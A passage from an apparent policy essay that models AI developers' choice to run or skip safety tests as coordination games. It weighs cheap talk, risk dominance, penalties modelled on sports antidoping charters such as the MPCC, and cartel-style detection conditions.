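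In that example, x is +1 and each firm's cost may be 10, 90 or 110. Firms with a cost of 10 or 110 send one message, and firms with a cost of 90 send another. Sending the second message lowers the chance that the other firm will invest from a half to a third, but the sender learns exactly when the other will invest. This matters a lot to a firm with a cost of 90, which has to be 90% sure that the other will invest before it can risk investing itself.

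### How a rare skipper can start a race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) uses a similar idea to show that talk can work when the players are much less certain about each other. It starts with a harder version of the problem, in which two governments decide whether to acquire new weapons and almost every type of government would prefer that neither did. The reasoning applies to any coordination game in which the players have private, unrelated reasons for their choices, so it also covers a choice between skipping tests and running them.

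Suppose each developer would suffer a loss, c, from skipping the tests, such as the damage it expects from its own untested model, and that only it knows the size of this loss. If both test, each gets 0. A developer that skips always loses c, but gains a small amount, μ, if its rival tests. A developer that tests alone loses d, which is larger than any possible value of c. A developer with c below μ will skip whatever its rival does. Any other developer would test if it were sure that its rival would.

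If a developer thinks that its rival will skip with probability p, skipping is at least as good as testing when

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose μ is 0.1, d is 20, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Only 1% of possible rivals skip testing whatever the other developer does. But a 1% chance of losing 20 makes a developer skip if its own cost is below about 0.3, which is true of 3% of possible developers. If 3% skip, skipping is also safer for anyone with a cost below 0.7, which raises the share to 7%. The share then rises to 15%, 31%, 62% and finally 100%. In the only equilibrium, both developers are certain to race, even though there is a 98% chance that both would rather have tested together.

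Baliga and Sjöström trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Neither man wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

The fear doesn't always spread this far. Let F(c) be the probability that a rival's cost is below c. A race is certain when F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Roughly, there must always be enough possible rivals with lower costs to frighten the developer with the next higher cost into skipping. Suppose that 1% of possible rivals always skip and the others all have costs between 5 and 10. A 1% risk only frightens developers with costs below 0.3, and the others' costs are all higher than that, so they can go on testing.

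This is why it matters whether developers come in two distinct types or differ by degrees. A small chance that a rival is greedy does little harm if the only alternative is an ordinary stag hunter, but it can ruin cooperation if rivals can also fall anywhere between the two. Differences by degree seem more realistic for companies, though they may not be spread widely enough to meet the multiplier condition.

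### How talk can stop the race

Suppose both developers announce "test" or "skip" at the same moment before they choose (Baliga and Sjöström call these messages Dove and Hawk). In the simplest arrangement, developers that lose little by skipping say "skip" and all others say "test". Baliga and Sjöström prove that this arrangement always ends in a race. A developer that always skips wants its rival to test, so it would rather say "test" as well.

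The solution divides developers into three groups by their cost of skipping. Very tough developers have the lowest costs, and they say "test" but then skip. Fairly tough developers have intermediate costs, and they say "skip". Normal developers have the highest costs, and they say "test" and are willing to do it. What happens next depends on both messages.

| | B says "test" | B says "skip" |
|---|---|---|
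| A says "test" | Normal developers test, very tough ones skip | Both skip |
| A says "skip" | Both skip | Both test |

Oddly, two developers that both say "skip" go on to test. A developer that always skips would have said "test", so each learns that the other is not that kind.

Each group has a reason to stick to its message. A very tough developer wants its rival to test, and most rivals are normal developers that will test if they hear "test". A normal developer also says "test", because saying "skip" would usually lead to a race, and skipping hurts it a lot. A fairly tough developer cares most about doing the same as its rival. If it said "test", it would have to risk testing alone or skip against every rival. By saying "skip", it ends up in more races but always knows what its rival will do.

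Fear of the few developers that always skip testing spreads to normal developers through the fairly tough ones, so separating out the fairly tough developers stops it from spreading. A normal developer that hears "test" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. As long as very tough rivals are rare, testing is worth the risk.

Under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, with the numbers used above, about 7% of developers are very tough, 11% are fairly tough and 81% are normal. With talk, both developers test about 68% of the time, whereas without it they never do. If the share that always skips falls from 1% to 0.1%, both test about 88% of the time, and as that share approaches zero, joint testing becomes almost certain.

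So talk is not always useless when each side wants the other to cooperate. Aumann is still partly right, because the most dangerous developers promise to test just as the most cooperative ones do. The promise is informative only because the developers in between say something else. But it is hard to picture a company announcing that it will skip safety tests in the hope that its rival says the same. If every company found that too embarrassing, all of them would promise to test and the fear would spread as before.

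Talk also leaves normal developers open to exploitation. In the 68% example, there is about a 12% chance that one developer tests while the other skips. Baliga and Sjöström show that some exploitation is unavoidable in any equilibrium where talk sometimes prevents a race, because a developer that always skips will never reveal this. They illustrate the danger with the naval accord of 1935, in which Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's. The British knew it was hard to judge Hitler's real strength but thought he was worth trusting. He had no intention of keeping to the treaty. By contrast, Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere about the test ban treaty they signed in 1963.

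The good result isn't guaranteed either. The developers might ignore each other's messages, or settle into another equilibrium of the same kind in which they test together only about half the time. And if they both know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't help.

### Risk as the deciding factor

Other theorists have tried to explain which equilibrium players reach by looking at risk rather than talk. Harsanyi and Selten set out the best-known theory in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). In a game like this one, their test multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for joint testing and 7 × 7 = 49 for joint skipping, so joint skipping is risk-dominant.

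However, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so their full theory favours joint testing. Harsanyi and Selten knew this priority was hard to justify, according to *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993).

Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to show why the better outcome may not be the natural one. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. They believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first. The bet is worth taking only if you are at least 90% sure the other person will accept, which is close to the 87.5% certainty that a developer needs.

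van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, then gave risk dominance a firmer basis. They assumed that the players see their payoffs with slight errors, and proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the table where a developer that skips testing gets 7 whatever its rival does. Suppose the value of skipping is uncertain, and each developer makes its own nearly correct estimate of it. A developer that tests still gets 8 if its rival also tests and 0 if its rival skips.

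A developer that estimates skipping is worth more than 8 will skip, because testing can't be worth that much. If its estimate is exactly 8, its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower. The rival skips if its estimate is higher, so testing is worth at most half of 8, or 4, and the developer should skip. The same is true at slightly lower estimates, and once developers with those estimates skip, it becomes true at lower estimates still. Repeating this step shows that developers should skip at any estimate above 4, so at 7 both skip. At 4, skipping is no better than testing. A similar argument, starting with developers that think skipping is worth less than nothing, shows that anyone with an estimate below 4 should test.

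The errors can be tiny. Both developers may be practically certain that skipping is worth about 7, but neither can rule out that its rival thinks that it thinks that its rival thinks, and so on, that skipping is worth more than 8. Van Damme and Carlsson's *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* describes hunters in a similar position, who each look around the forest and estimate how many hares there are. A hunter may abandon the stag even when he sees too few hares to be worth the trouble.

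The threshold falls as the number of players rises. Van Damme and Carlsson calculate it by treating every possible number of cooperators among the other players as equally likely. If testing pays off only when all six developers test, each developer puts the chance that the other five will all test at one in six. Testing then makes sense only if skipping is worth less than about 1.3, compared with 4 when there are two developers. If testing still pays off with one holdout, the threshold is about 2.7. These figures depend on the errors that van Damme and Carlsson assume. Pauzner and his co-authors later proved that with more players or choices, which equilibrium survives can depend on fine details of the errors.

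The argument also depends on the developers being uncertain about something they have in common. Cooperation can survive in another version, where each hunter independently has a small chance of coming across a hare. If joint testing is worth 8 and skipping is normally worth 7, six developers can still test together as long as each has at most about a 2.6% chance of being tempted to skip.

AI developers probably face both kinds of uncertainty. They are all estimating the same market and dangers, but each has its own finances, investors and leaders. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows that large enough private differences can also make a race certain.

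When the uncertainty is about something shared, talk may help by giving developers better information. Baliga and Sjöström cite research showing that a precise enough public signal can restore both equilibria, because each player then has a good idea of what the others know. If developers are skipping tests because they have made separate guesses about the value of a head start or the danger of the models, a published estimate that they all accept might help more than further promises. They would still need some reason to expect each other to test, but that expectation could then hold.

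## The case for a charter modelled on antidoping

Promises and shared information can't persuade a developer to test if it would gain by skipping the test while its rival tests. A charter with penalties might, by making skipping less profitable. Sport has long faced a similar problem, because an athlete may gain by doping whatever other athletes do, and officials often fail to catch it. A charter for AI developers could treat a skipped safety test much as sport treats a banned drug. This is only an analogy, since the economic models of doping were designed for athletes.

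### Why athletes dope when they would rather not

Suppose two equally good runners compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. The health risks and bad conscience from doping reduce a runner's payoff by 10. Doping raises a runner's chance of winning from 50% to 70% if the other runner is clean. If both dope, each has a 50% chance again.

A clean runner can expect 50 against a clean rival and 30 against a doped one. A doped runner can expect 60 against a clean rival and 40 against a doped one. Doping adds 10 in either case, so both runners dope and get 40 each, instead of the 50 each they would have got by staying clean. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) trace the idea to work by Gunnar Breivik, and list Haugen's *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (2004) among the later papers that use it. Bird and Wagner (1997), in *Sport as a Common Property Resource*,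 describe the same problem for any number of athletes. An athlete who wants badly enough to win will dope regardless of how many others do, and if everyone dopes, they all damage their health without much change in anyone's chances of winning.

*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) shows that this is true only of evenly matched athletes. Suppose a favourite beats an underdog 80% of the time when both are clean. If only one of them dopes, doping adds 3 percentage points to the favourite's chance of winning but 20 to the underdog's, because the underdog has more room to improve. The prize is still worth 100 and doping still costs 10. The favourite has no reason to dope against a clean underdog, but will dope to cancel out the advantage of a doped one. The underdog wants to dope only if the favourite is clean. Whatever the two choose, one of them would do better by switching, so in equilibrium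 both randomise. The favourite dopes about 59% of the time and the underdog about 41%, and the favourite's chance of winning falls to about 78%.

A leading AI developer might be in the favourite's position, content to test as long as its rivals do but unwilling to let a weaker company catch up by skipping the tests. If so, a penalty large enough to deter the weaker company would also remove the leader's reason to skip them.

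### What a charter does

A charter has to define the offence. Sports officials mostly do this with a list of banned substances. According to Berentsen, Bird and Wagner criticise this approach because it encourages people to invent drugs that aren't on the list. Tietzel and Muller (2003), in *The peculiar economics of doping in sports*, propose an abstract definition instead. Developers would face the same choice. A company can train its models to pass the specific tests a charter lists and little else, but if the charter requires "adequate" testing instead, companies can argue indefinitely about what is adequate.

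Bird and Wagner propose a drug diary as an alternative. Athletes may take any drug but must record it, and officials punish them if a random test finds one they left out. A charter for AI could similarly let each developer choose its tests but require it to publish exactly what it did. The offence would then be publishing a false record, which is easier to define than inadequate testing, though not necessarily easier to detect.

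A charter also states the penalties, so a company can work out in advance what it risks by skipping testing. It also makes membership public, which lets outsiders favour members and notice when one leaves. The professional cycling team Decathlon CMA CGM, for example, publishes the commitments it has accepted under the sport's voluntary charter.

Finally, a charter body could rank its members by conduct. This would give developers a reason to do more than the minimum, because customers could reward those that ranked higher. But the ranking could reflect only what its compilers knew, so a developer that secretly skipped its tests would save time and still rank as high as one that ran them.

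### How large the penalty must be

In the second payoff table, a developer gets 11 by skipping testing while its rival tests. If both developers have signed a charter that imposes a penalty of F on any member caught skipping, and the probability of detection is d, then the expected penalty for skipping is dF.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 9, 9 | 0, 11 − dF |
| A skips | 11 − dF, 0 | 7 − dF, 7 − dF |

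If B tests, A gets 9 by testing and 11 − dF by skipping. Joint testing is therefore stable when

11 − dF ≤ 9, or F ≥ 2/d.

With a penalty of 8, the charter needs to catch at least a quarter of skippers. If it catches half of them, skipping costs 4 on average and the table becomes:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| A skips | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is still a stag hunt. A should test if 9p ≥ 7p + 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that B will test. A must therefore be at least 60% confident that B will test, compared with 87.5% in the original stag hunt. If there are six developers and joint testing requires all of them, each must be about 90% confident that each of the others will test, compared with 97.4% before.

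More generally, for testing to be worthwhile, A must be at least (7 − dF)/5 confident that its rival will test, where dF is the average penalty. If the average penalty is below 2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2 and 7 it is a stag hunt, and above 4.5 testing is also risk-dominant. If the average penalty exceeds 7, a developer should test even if it is sure that its rival won't.

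So a charter only has to remove the gain from skipping tests while others test. It doesn't have to catch everyone who skips, or make testing the best choice in all circumstances. Once that gain is gone, "we will test" is self-committing, and talk can help raise confidence that others will test from, say, 50% to 60%. Aumann's objection still applies. In the last table, a skipper gets 7 if its rival tests and 3 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to promise to test even if it plans to skip.

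The penalty has to be very large if detection is rare. At d = 0.01 it must be at least 200, more than 22 times what a developer earns from a release when everyone tests. It must also grow with the value of a head start. If skipping alone were worth 13 instead of 11, the required penalty would double at every value of d. Berentsen finds the same in sport, and suggests that rising prizes and salaries may have driven a surge in doping cases in the late 1990s.

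Raising the penalty in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't always create a stag hunt before it solves the dilemma. It does here because skipping the tests gains a developer 2 if its rival tests but 7 if its rival skips. For the two equal runners, doping gains 10 either way, so both would still dope if the average fine were 9, and both would stay clean if it were 11, whatever each expected the other to do. In Berentsen's model of unequal athletes, a medium-sized penalty can lead to only one of them doping. The case for combining a charter with talk therefore assumes that a developer loses a great deal by testing when its rival doesn't.

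### When the innocent pay

Drug tests sometimes fail clean athletes. A charter for AI could make the same mistake, for instance if an honest developer's model caused an accident that looked like the result of skipped tests. Let f be the probability that the charter wrongly penalises a developer that tested. Joint testing is now stable when 9 − fF ≥ 11 − dF, or

F ≥ 2/(d − f).

If d is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the penalty must be at least 5 instead of 4. But if d is 0.01 and f is 0.005, it must be at least 400. At a penalty of 400, an honest developer would lose an average of 2 per release to wrongful penalties. That would leave it with 7, the same as if there were no charter and everyone skipped testing.

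Berentsen proves a result of this kind for sport. As a test gets worse at telling doped athletes from clean ones, the penalty needed to deter doping can grow without limit. But a heavy penalty makes competing pointless for a weak athlete, who has little chance of winning and some chance of a wrongful fine. When every offender faces the same penalty, there may be no amount that both deters doping and keeps everyone in the competition.

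His solution is to impose larger fines on winners who fail a drug test than on losers who fail one. He calls this a ranking-based scheme, where the ranking is the order in which athletes finish. Doping makes an athlete more likely to win, and so more likely to face the larger fine. This can deter doping even when the test is no better than chance. The scheme also tends to need fewer tests, although the law may limit how much officials can fine a winner.

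For AI developers, the equivalent penalty for skipping tests would grow with a model's sales. A company that skipped tests to win the market would then risk more than one whose model sold badly, and a small developer would have less to fear from signing. But honest market leaders would face the largest penalties if the charter was applied wrongly.

### How many dopers sport catches

Laboratories reported banned substances in 0.80% of the 288,865 samples they analysed for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. This doesn't reveal the detection probability, because nobody knows how many of the samples came from athletes who doped.

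*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the world athletics championships in Daegu and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about the birthday. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they had knowingly doped in the past year. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no", so they couldn't tell which question anyone had answered.

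They could still estimate the total. About a third of athletes get the harmless question, and half of those should say "yes", giving about 17 "yes" answers per 100 athletes. If there are 46 altogether, the other 29 come from the 67 athletes who got the doping question, so about 44% of athletes doped. The published estimates were 43.6% for Daegu and 57.1% for Doha. According to the University of Tübingen's *Many doping cases remain undiscovered in professional sport* (2017), 0.5% of drug tests at Daegu and 3.6% at Doha came back positive.

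The survey figures are in dispute. Athletes at both events also took another kind of survey, in which they reported only how many of five statements were true, four about birthdays and one about doping. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the average should have been 2 plus the proportion who doped. At both events the average was below 2, which would mean that a negative proportion of athletes had doped.

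*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) assumes that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low number. Correcting for this, it estimates that 21.2% doped at Daegu and 10.6% at Doha. A reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023), suggests that many athletes simply lost count. On that assumption, the same answers imply that at least 37% doped at Daegu and at least 40% at Doha.

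The best evidence on this dispute comes from a control question about dietary supplements. The counting method, as corrected by Petróczi and colleagues, found that 8.6% of the athletes in Doha took them, while other studies of elite athletes put the figure at around 70%. This gap makes the lower doping estimates hard to trust, but it doesn't prove the higher ones right. Petróczi and colleagues point out that most anonymous surveys in elite sport put doping between 0 and 25%, and Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, estimate that 22.6% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples have ever doped. Ulrich's side answers that many such surveys covered lesser competitions, where athletes have less reason to dope.

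Dividing the proportion of positive tests by the estimated proportion of dopers gives a very rough detection probability. The last column below shows the penalty that the AI developers' charter would need in the second payoff table if developers who skip testing were caught at the same rate.

| Event and survey estimate | Estimated dopers | Positive tests | Implied d | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
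| Daegu, higher | 43.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 174 |
| Daegu, lower | 21.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 85 |
| Doha, higher | 57.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 32 |
| Doha, lower | 10.6% | 3.6% | 34% | 6 |

These detection figures probably understate a doper's risk of being caught. The surveys asked about doping over a whole year, and an athlete who had stopped in time could pass a test at the event. Officials may also test the same athlete repeatedly, and a 2% chance of detection per test becomes 18% over ten independent tests. An AI company that releases two major models a year gives its rivals far fewer chances to catch it.

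### The biological passport

Drugs can leave the body within days, but their effects on the blood may last longer. The athlete biological passport uses this to detect doping indirectly. Officials measure features of an athlete's blood, such as the amount of haemoglobin and the proportion of young red cells, over several years and look for changes that are unlikely to have a natural cause. They compare each result with the athlete's own earlier ones, so they can spot levels that are unusual for that athlete but would look normal in someone else.

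Cycling introduced the passport in 2009 and athletics followed in 2011. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* reports that officials had by then punished more than 100 athletes on the basis of their profiles, and that the profiles also help officials decide whom to test for particular drugs. Both uses of the profiles raise d.

It is less clear that the passport has reduced doping. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, analysed blood from all the athletes at the world championships of 2011 and 2013. They estimated how many had doped by comparing the results with simulated populations of clean and doped athletes. They expected doping to fall after the passport came in, but their estimate for endurance athletes went from 18% to 15%, which could easily be chance. Two years may have been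 too short for athletes to learn how likely the new system was to catch them.

An AI developer's equivalent of the athlete biological passport could compare each new model's public behaviour with that of earlier ones. If a new model answered requests that the company's earlier models had always refused, rivals might suspect that the company had skipped some tests. But this would be weaker evidence than a change in an athlete's blood, because developers change their models on purpose, while a healthy athlete's blood has a fairly stable baseline.

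### A voluntary charter in cycling

Most antidoping rules are compulsory for anyone who wants to compete. Sport's closest equivalent to a charter among AI developers is probably the Mouvement pour un cyclisme crédible (MPCC, or movement for credible cycling). Seven French teams founded it in 2007, after a major doping scandal, to protest that the teams' association had failed to adopt an ethical charter (Cyclingnews, *MPCC to suspend cortisol testing as WADA ban injectable corticosteroids*).

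MPCC's *Internal Rules* (2022) go further than the official rules. A team must withdraw a rider from a race as soon as it learns of a positive test. It may not hire anyone for two years after the end of a doping suspension longer than six months, except riders who confess or cooperate promptly. A team with two positive tests in 12 months must stop racing for eight days, and a team with three in 24 months must stop for four weeks. These rules give managers a reason to watch their riders, whom they see far more often than any official does.

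Nearly all these penalties depend on official tests or proceedings. The MPCC therefore adds to F and leaves d mostly to the authorities. The main exception was its check on cortisol, a hormone that can fall unusually low in riders who have taken cortisone-type drugs. A rider with low cortisol had to rest for at least eight days, even though racing with low cortisol broke no official rule.

This check drove several teams out. Lotto-Jumbo left in June 2015, after a low reading kept George Bennett out of the Giro d'Italia and the team questioned the test's accuracy, according to SBS's *Dumoulin quits clean cycling body over ketones and Paris-Nice 'farce'*. Astana let Lars Boom start that year's Tour de France despite a low reading. The MPCC suspended the team and later expelled it, as Cycling Weekly's *Astana ejected from MPCC over doping issues* reports. Lampre-Merida had also left, and Katusha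 and Orica-GreenEDGE followed in February 2016. By then the MPCC had only seven members in cycling's top division, according to *Katusha and Orica-GreenEDGE Leave Anti-Doping Federation MPCC* (Faiss, 2016).

The teams had some grounds for complaint. According to Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* (2018), the MPCC itself said that there was no standard lower limit for cortisol and that the test was meant to protect riders' health rather than detect doping. A team could lose a rider on the eve of a major race without anyone accusing him of wrongdoing. But inrng's *Abolish the MPCC* (2015) puts most of the blame on teams that joined voluntarily and then tried to get round the rules, and argues that such a body is only as strong as its members want it to be.

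The option to leave limits the penalty a charter can impose. A developer caught skipping tests can accept the penalty F and stay, or leave and lose M, the value of its membership. It will leave if F is larger than M, so the real penalty is never more than M, and joint testing is stable only if M is also at least 2/d. Even if the charter catches a quarter of skippers (d = 1/4), membership must be worth at least 8. Joint testing gives each developer only 2 more per release than joint skipping does. Unless a departing member keeps losing that benefit over many releases, most of the value of membership has to come from outside the agreement.

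The company that organises the Tour de France reserves its discretionary invitations for members of the MPCC, a voluntary antidoping group of cycling teams. Rouleur's *Roger Legeay* reports that 16 of the 17 second-division teams belong. Top-division teams enter the Tour automatically, and their membership has been much less consistent. The two divisions differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if teams join mainly for the invitations. The equivalent for AI might be large customers that refuse to buy from developers outside the charter.

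It is hard to say whether the MPCC has reduced doping. *Cycling doping cases fell again in 2025* (van Looijengoed) reports that professional cycling had fewer doping cases that year, by the MPCC's own count. But the number of cases depends on both how many people dope and how many of them the authorities catch, and official testing also changed during these years. Crediting the charter with the decline would require comparing its members with similar teams outside it.

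The MPCC may have been more useful for trying out rules. In 2015 inrng wanted cycling's governing body to adopt the cortisol rules and make the MPCC unnecessary. WADA banned injected and oral corticosteroids during competition from 2022, and the MPCC suspended its own cortisol tests that year. This sequence shows that members can live under a stricter rule for years before it becomes compulsory, though it doesn't show that the charter influenced WADA.

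### Where the analogy fails

Antidoping may catch few offenders, but it has powerful institutions behind it. Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility* describes how they work. Athletes who enter an official competition accept responsibility for any banned substance in their bodies, even if they took it unintentionally. A serious first offence can bring a four-year ban. Governments and the Olympic movement fund WADA, and a UNESCO convention requires countries to align their laws with WADA's standards. The MPCC could be small and voluntary because these institutions already existed, whereas a charter among AI developers would have no such support.

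The power to exclude matters most. A sports federation can keep a runner out of a race, but OpenAI can't stop Google from selling a model. Even in sport, exclusion works only while athletes have no better competition to enter. The organisers of the Enhanced Games, a competition announced for May 2026 that permits some banned drugs, offered $250,000 for each event won and possible bonuses of $1 million. An AI company that left a charter would still have its products and customers.

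Detecting a skipped safety test is also different from detecting doping. Athletes come to the same place on a known date, so officials can take blood from all of them and have a laboratory look for traces of doping. Skipping a safety test is an omission, and it leaves no trace in the finished model that an outsider could reliably find. A developer can show records of its tests, but somebody has to judge whether they are complete.

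Sport's institutions have also failed when powerful organisations wanted them to. East German doctors and coaches gave athletes steroids without telling them what the drugs were, and Russia ran a state-sponsored doping scheme for years. The AI parallel would be a company where the leaders decide to skip the tests and hide it, rather than one where a careless employee skips them.

Bird and Wagner concluded in 1997 that athletes' own norms were the only hope of controlling doping, because it was becoming so hard to observe. They pointed to golf, where players follow many rules that nobody else could check. Fink and Smith argue in *Norms in Sport* that Tour de France riders can enforce unofficial rules among themselves if they can watch and punish each other easily enough.

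A norm can deter people even when detection is unlikely. If skipping a test lowers a developer's payoff by g through shame or lost morale, whether or not anyone outside finds out, joint testing is stable when 11 − g − dF ≤ 9. With g = 1, the necessary penalty is half as large as before. With g = 2, no penalty is necessary. But shame may deter a large company less than it deters a golfer from cheating, because the people who decide to skip a test may not be the ones who feel ashamed.

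## The case that unseen defection defeats the agreement

A developer that would feel no shame about skipping a test may still have no reason to skip it. In the stag hunt, it loses a point by skipping while its rival tests, even if nobody finds out, so secrecy doesn't help it. In the prisoner's dilemma, skipping gains it two points, and only the fear of discovery can stop it.

Much of the argument about verifiers therefore depends on whether the payoff for skipping alone is closer to 8 or to 11. If it is 8, developers need a verifier only for reassurance, but if it is 11, the verifier has to expose skipped tests so that someone can respond.

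The number also determines how many developers need checking. Suppose a verifier can watch only A, and confirms that A has tested before B makes its choice. If skipping alone pays 8, B now prefers to test, so checking one developer gets both to test. If it pays 11, B skips and A is left with 0. (With six developers, checking one helps less even in the stag hunt, because each of the others still has four rivals to worry about.)

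The classic statement of the pessimistic view comes from the economics of cartels. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) considered firms that agree to keep prices high although each could earn more by secretly cutting its own. He treated it as an axiom of human behaviour that an agreement must be enforced if any party could profit by breaking it. Many price-fixing conspiracies had collapsed because of secret price cuts, though he admitted that the record is biased because successful conspiracies are less likely to come to light. A developer that gets 11 by being the only one to skip testing faces the same temptation, even though safety testing is a better cause than price-fixing.

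### How much detection the agreement needs

A developer that cheats today could pay for it on later releases. Suppose both test every model until a skipped test comes to light, and from then on both skip for good. A developer that skips once gains 11 − 9 = 2 straight away. With probability d, the others find out, and it then gets 7 instead of 9 on every later release. A loss of 2 on every release from the next one onwards is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Testing is therefore at least as good as skipping when

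δ·d·(9 − 7) ≥ (1 − δ)·(11 − 9),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d).

| Chance that a skipped test comes to light (d) | Weight the developer must give to the next release (δ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.5 |
| 0.25 | at least 0.8 |
| 0.1 | at least 0.91 |
| 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
| 0 | no solution |

If nobody can ever discover a skipped test (d = 0), the agreement holds only if δ is at least 1. But δ is always less than 1, because a developer gives the next release less weight than the present one. The threat to stop cooperating therefore deters no developer, however patient.

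The lower δ is, the higher the chance of discovery, d, must be for a developer to keep testing. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year and releases two major models a year has a δ of about 0.95, so a 5% chance of discovery would be enough. δ also falls if the next release may not matter. If the same company sees a one-in-five chance that the present release will settle the race, its δ is about 0.76, and it will test only if d is at least 31%.

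The agreement does even worse if everyone knows which release will be the last one that matters. Neither developer has anything to lose by skipping tests on that release, so both skip them. Since they will do so whatever happens earlier, they also have nothing to lose by skipping tests on the release before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release, back to the present one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a widespread view that the race does have an endpoint. On this view, whoever first controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every kind of thinking, could dominate everyone else. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between two nations, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. The gain from cheating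 again equals the loss when cooperation ends, so the condition would again be δ ≥ 1/(1 + d), although they warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.

They don't accept the view themselves, because they think AGI may not give the winner such power and that racing greatly raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. They allow that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but think it implausible that any opponent is. A player who would race only if the other player did is in a stag hunt.

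Skipping some of the tests may be harder to deter than skipping them all. Suppose δ is 0.85 and a company that skips every test has a 25% chance of being caught, which is enough to deter it. If it runs half the tests instead, it might gain only 1, but its chance of being caught might fall to 5%. Deterring that would take a δ of 0.91.

All these figures assume that developers can't tell from their own payoffs whether a rival skipped a test. In the payoff table, a developer that tests while its rival skips gets 0 instead of 9. If it could see that payoff immediately, it would know what its rival had done, and d would be 1. In practice, a company that loses customers may just have the worse model, and harm from an untested model may take a year to appear. It is reasonable to assume that payoffs arrive late or depend heavily on luck for one or two releases. The assumption is less reasonable over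 many releases, because a company that kept getting 0 would presumably start to look for the reason.

Stigler also gives a reason why secrets may be hard to keep. If a firm secretly cuts its price for n customers and a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each cut, the chance that the rival hears of at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 customers. The same formula applies to employees who know about a skipped test. If each has a 1% chance of revealing it, five employees give a d of about 5%, so δ must be at least 0.95. With a hundred employees, δ need only be 0.61. A company where a few people can approve a release can therefore cheat much more easily.

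Stigler expects a cartel with weak enforcement to settle for prices only a little above the competitive level, which leaves its members less to gain by cheating. Developers could likewise agree on lighter tests, although these would catch less. Suppose lighter tests lower the payoff for joint testing from 9 to 8.5, but also lower the payoff for skipping alone from 11 to 9, because skipping a shorter test saves less time. With a 10% chance of discovery, δ then needs to be only 0.77 instead of 0.91.

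### Punishing accidents

Even if nobody can observe a skipped test, its consequences may be visible, but they are hard to tell apart from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game in which a player with a fair die would expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 might suggest that the die is loaded, but a player with a fair die would lose at least that many about 8% of the time. The same player would lose at least 40 rounds out of 100 only about 2% of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never.

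Stigler's cartel can detect cheating more easily because it has many customers. In his figures for two sellers, where 95% of buyers normally stay with their supplier, a cheating seller can raise its sales by 6.9% without arousing suspicion if there are 20 buyers, but only by 1.5% if there are 400. AI developers have far fewer observations. At two major releases a year, a company would need 25 years to observe 50 of a rival's releases.

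Developers could act on evidence of defection without waiting to be sure. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel might do this. Each firm agrees to restrict its output but can't see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then restricts output again. A firm that overproduces earns more at once but makes a return to competition more likely, and with the right trigger that risk outweighs the gain.

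In Green and Porter's model, price wars break out because demand is sometimes weak, even though no firm ever cheats and every firm knows this. In their example, each week has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war, which produces about one war a year. They add that these numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American railway freight in the 1880s.

AI developers could use accidents as the trigger. Suppose two developers each release a model in every round. The chance of a serious accident is 5% if both have tested and 20% if one has skipped testing. (The payoffs already include the average cost of accidents.) Both developers test until the first accident, then skip testing for good.

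Let V be the value of continuing to cooperate, over and above what a developer would get if both always skipped. Each round of joint testing adds 9 − 7 = 2, and cooperation survives the round with a probability of 95%, so

V = 2 + 0.95δV, or V = 2/(1 − 0.95δ).

A developer that skips a test gains 2 now, but it raises the chance of losing V from 5% to 20%. It will test if 0.15δV ≥ 2, which means

δ ≥ 10/11, or about 0.91.

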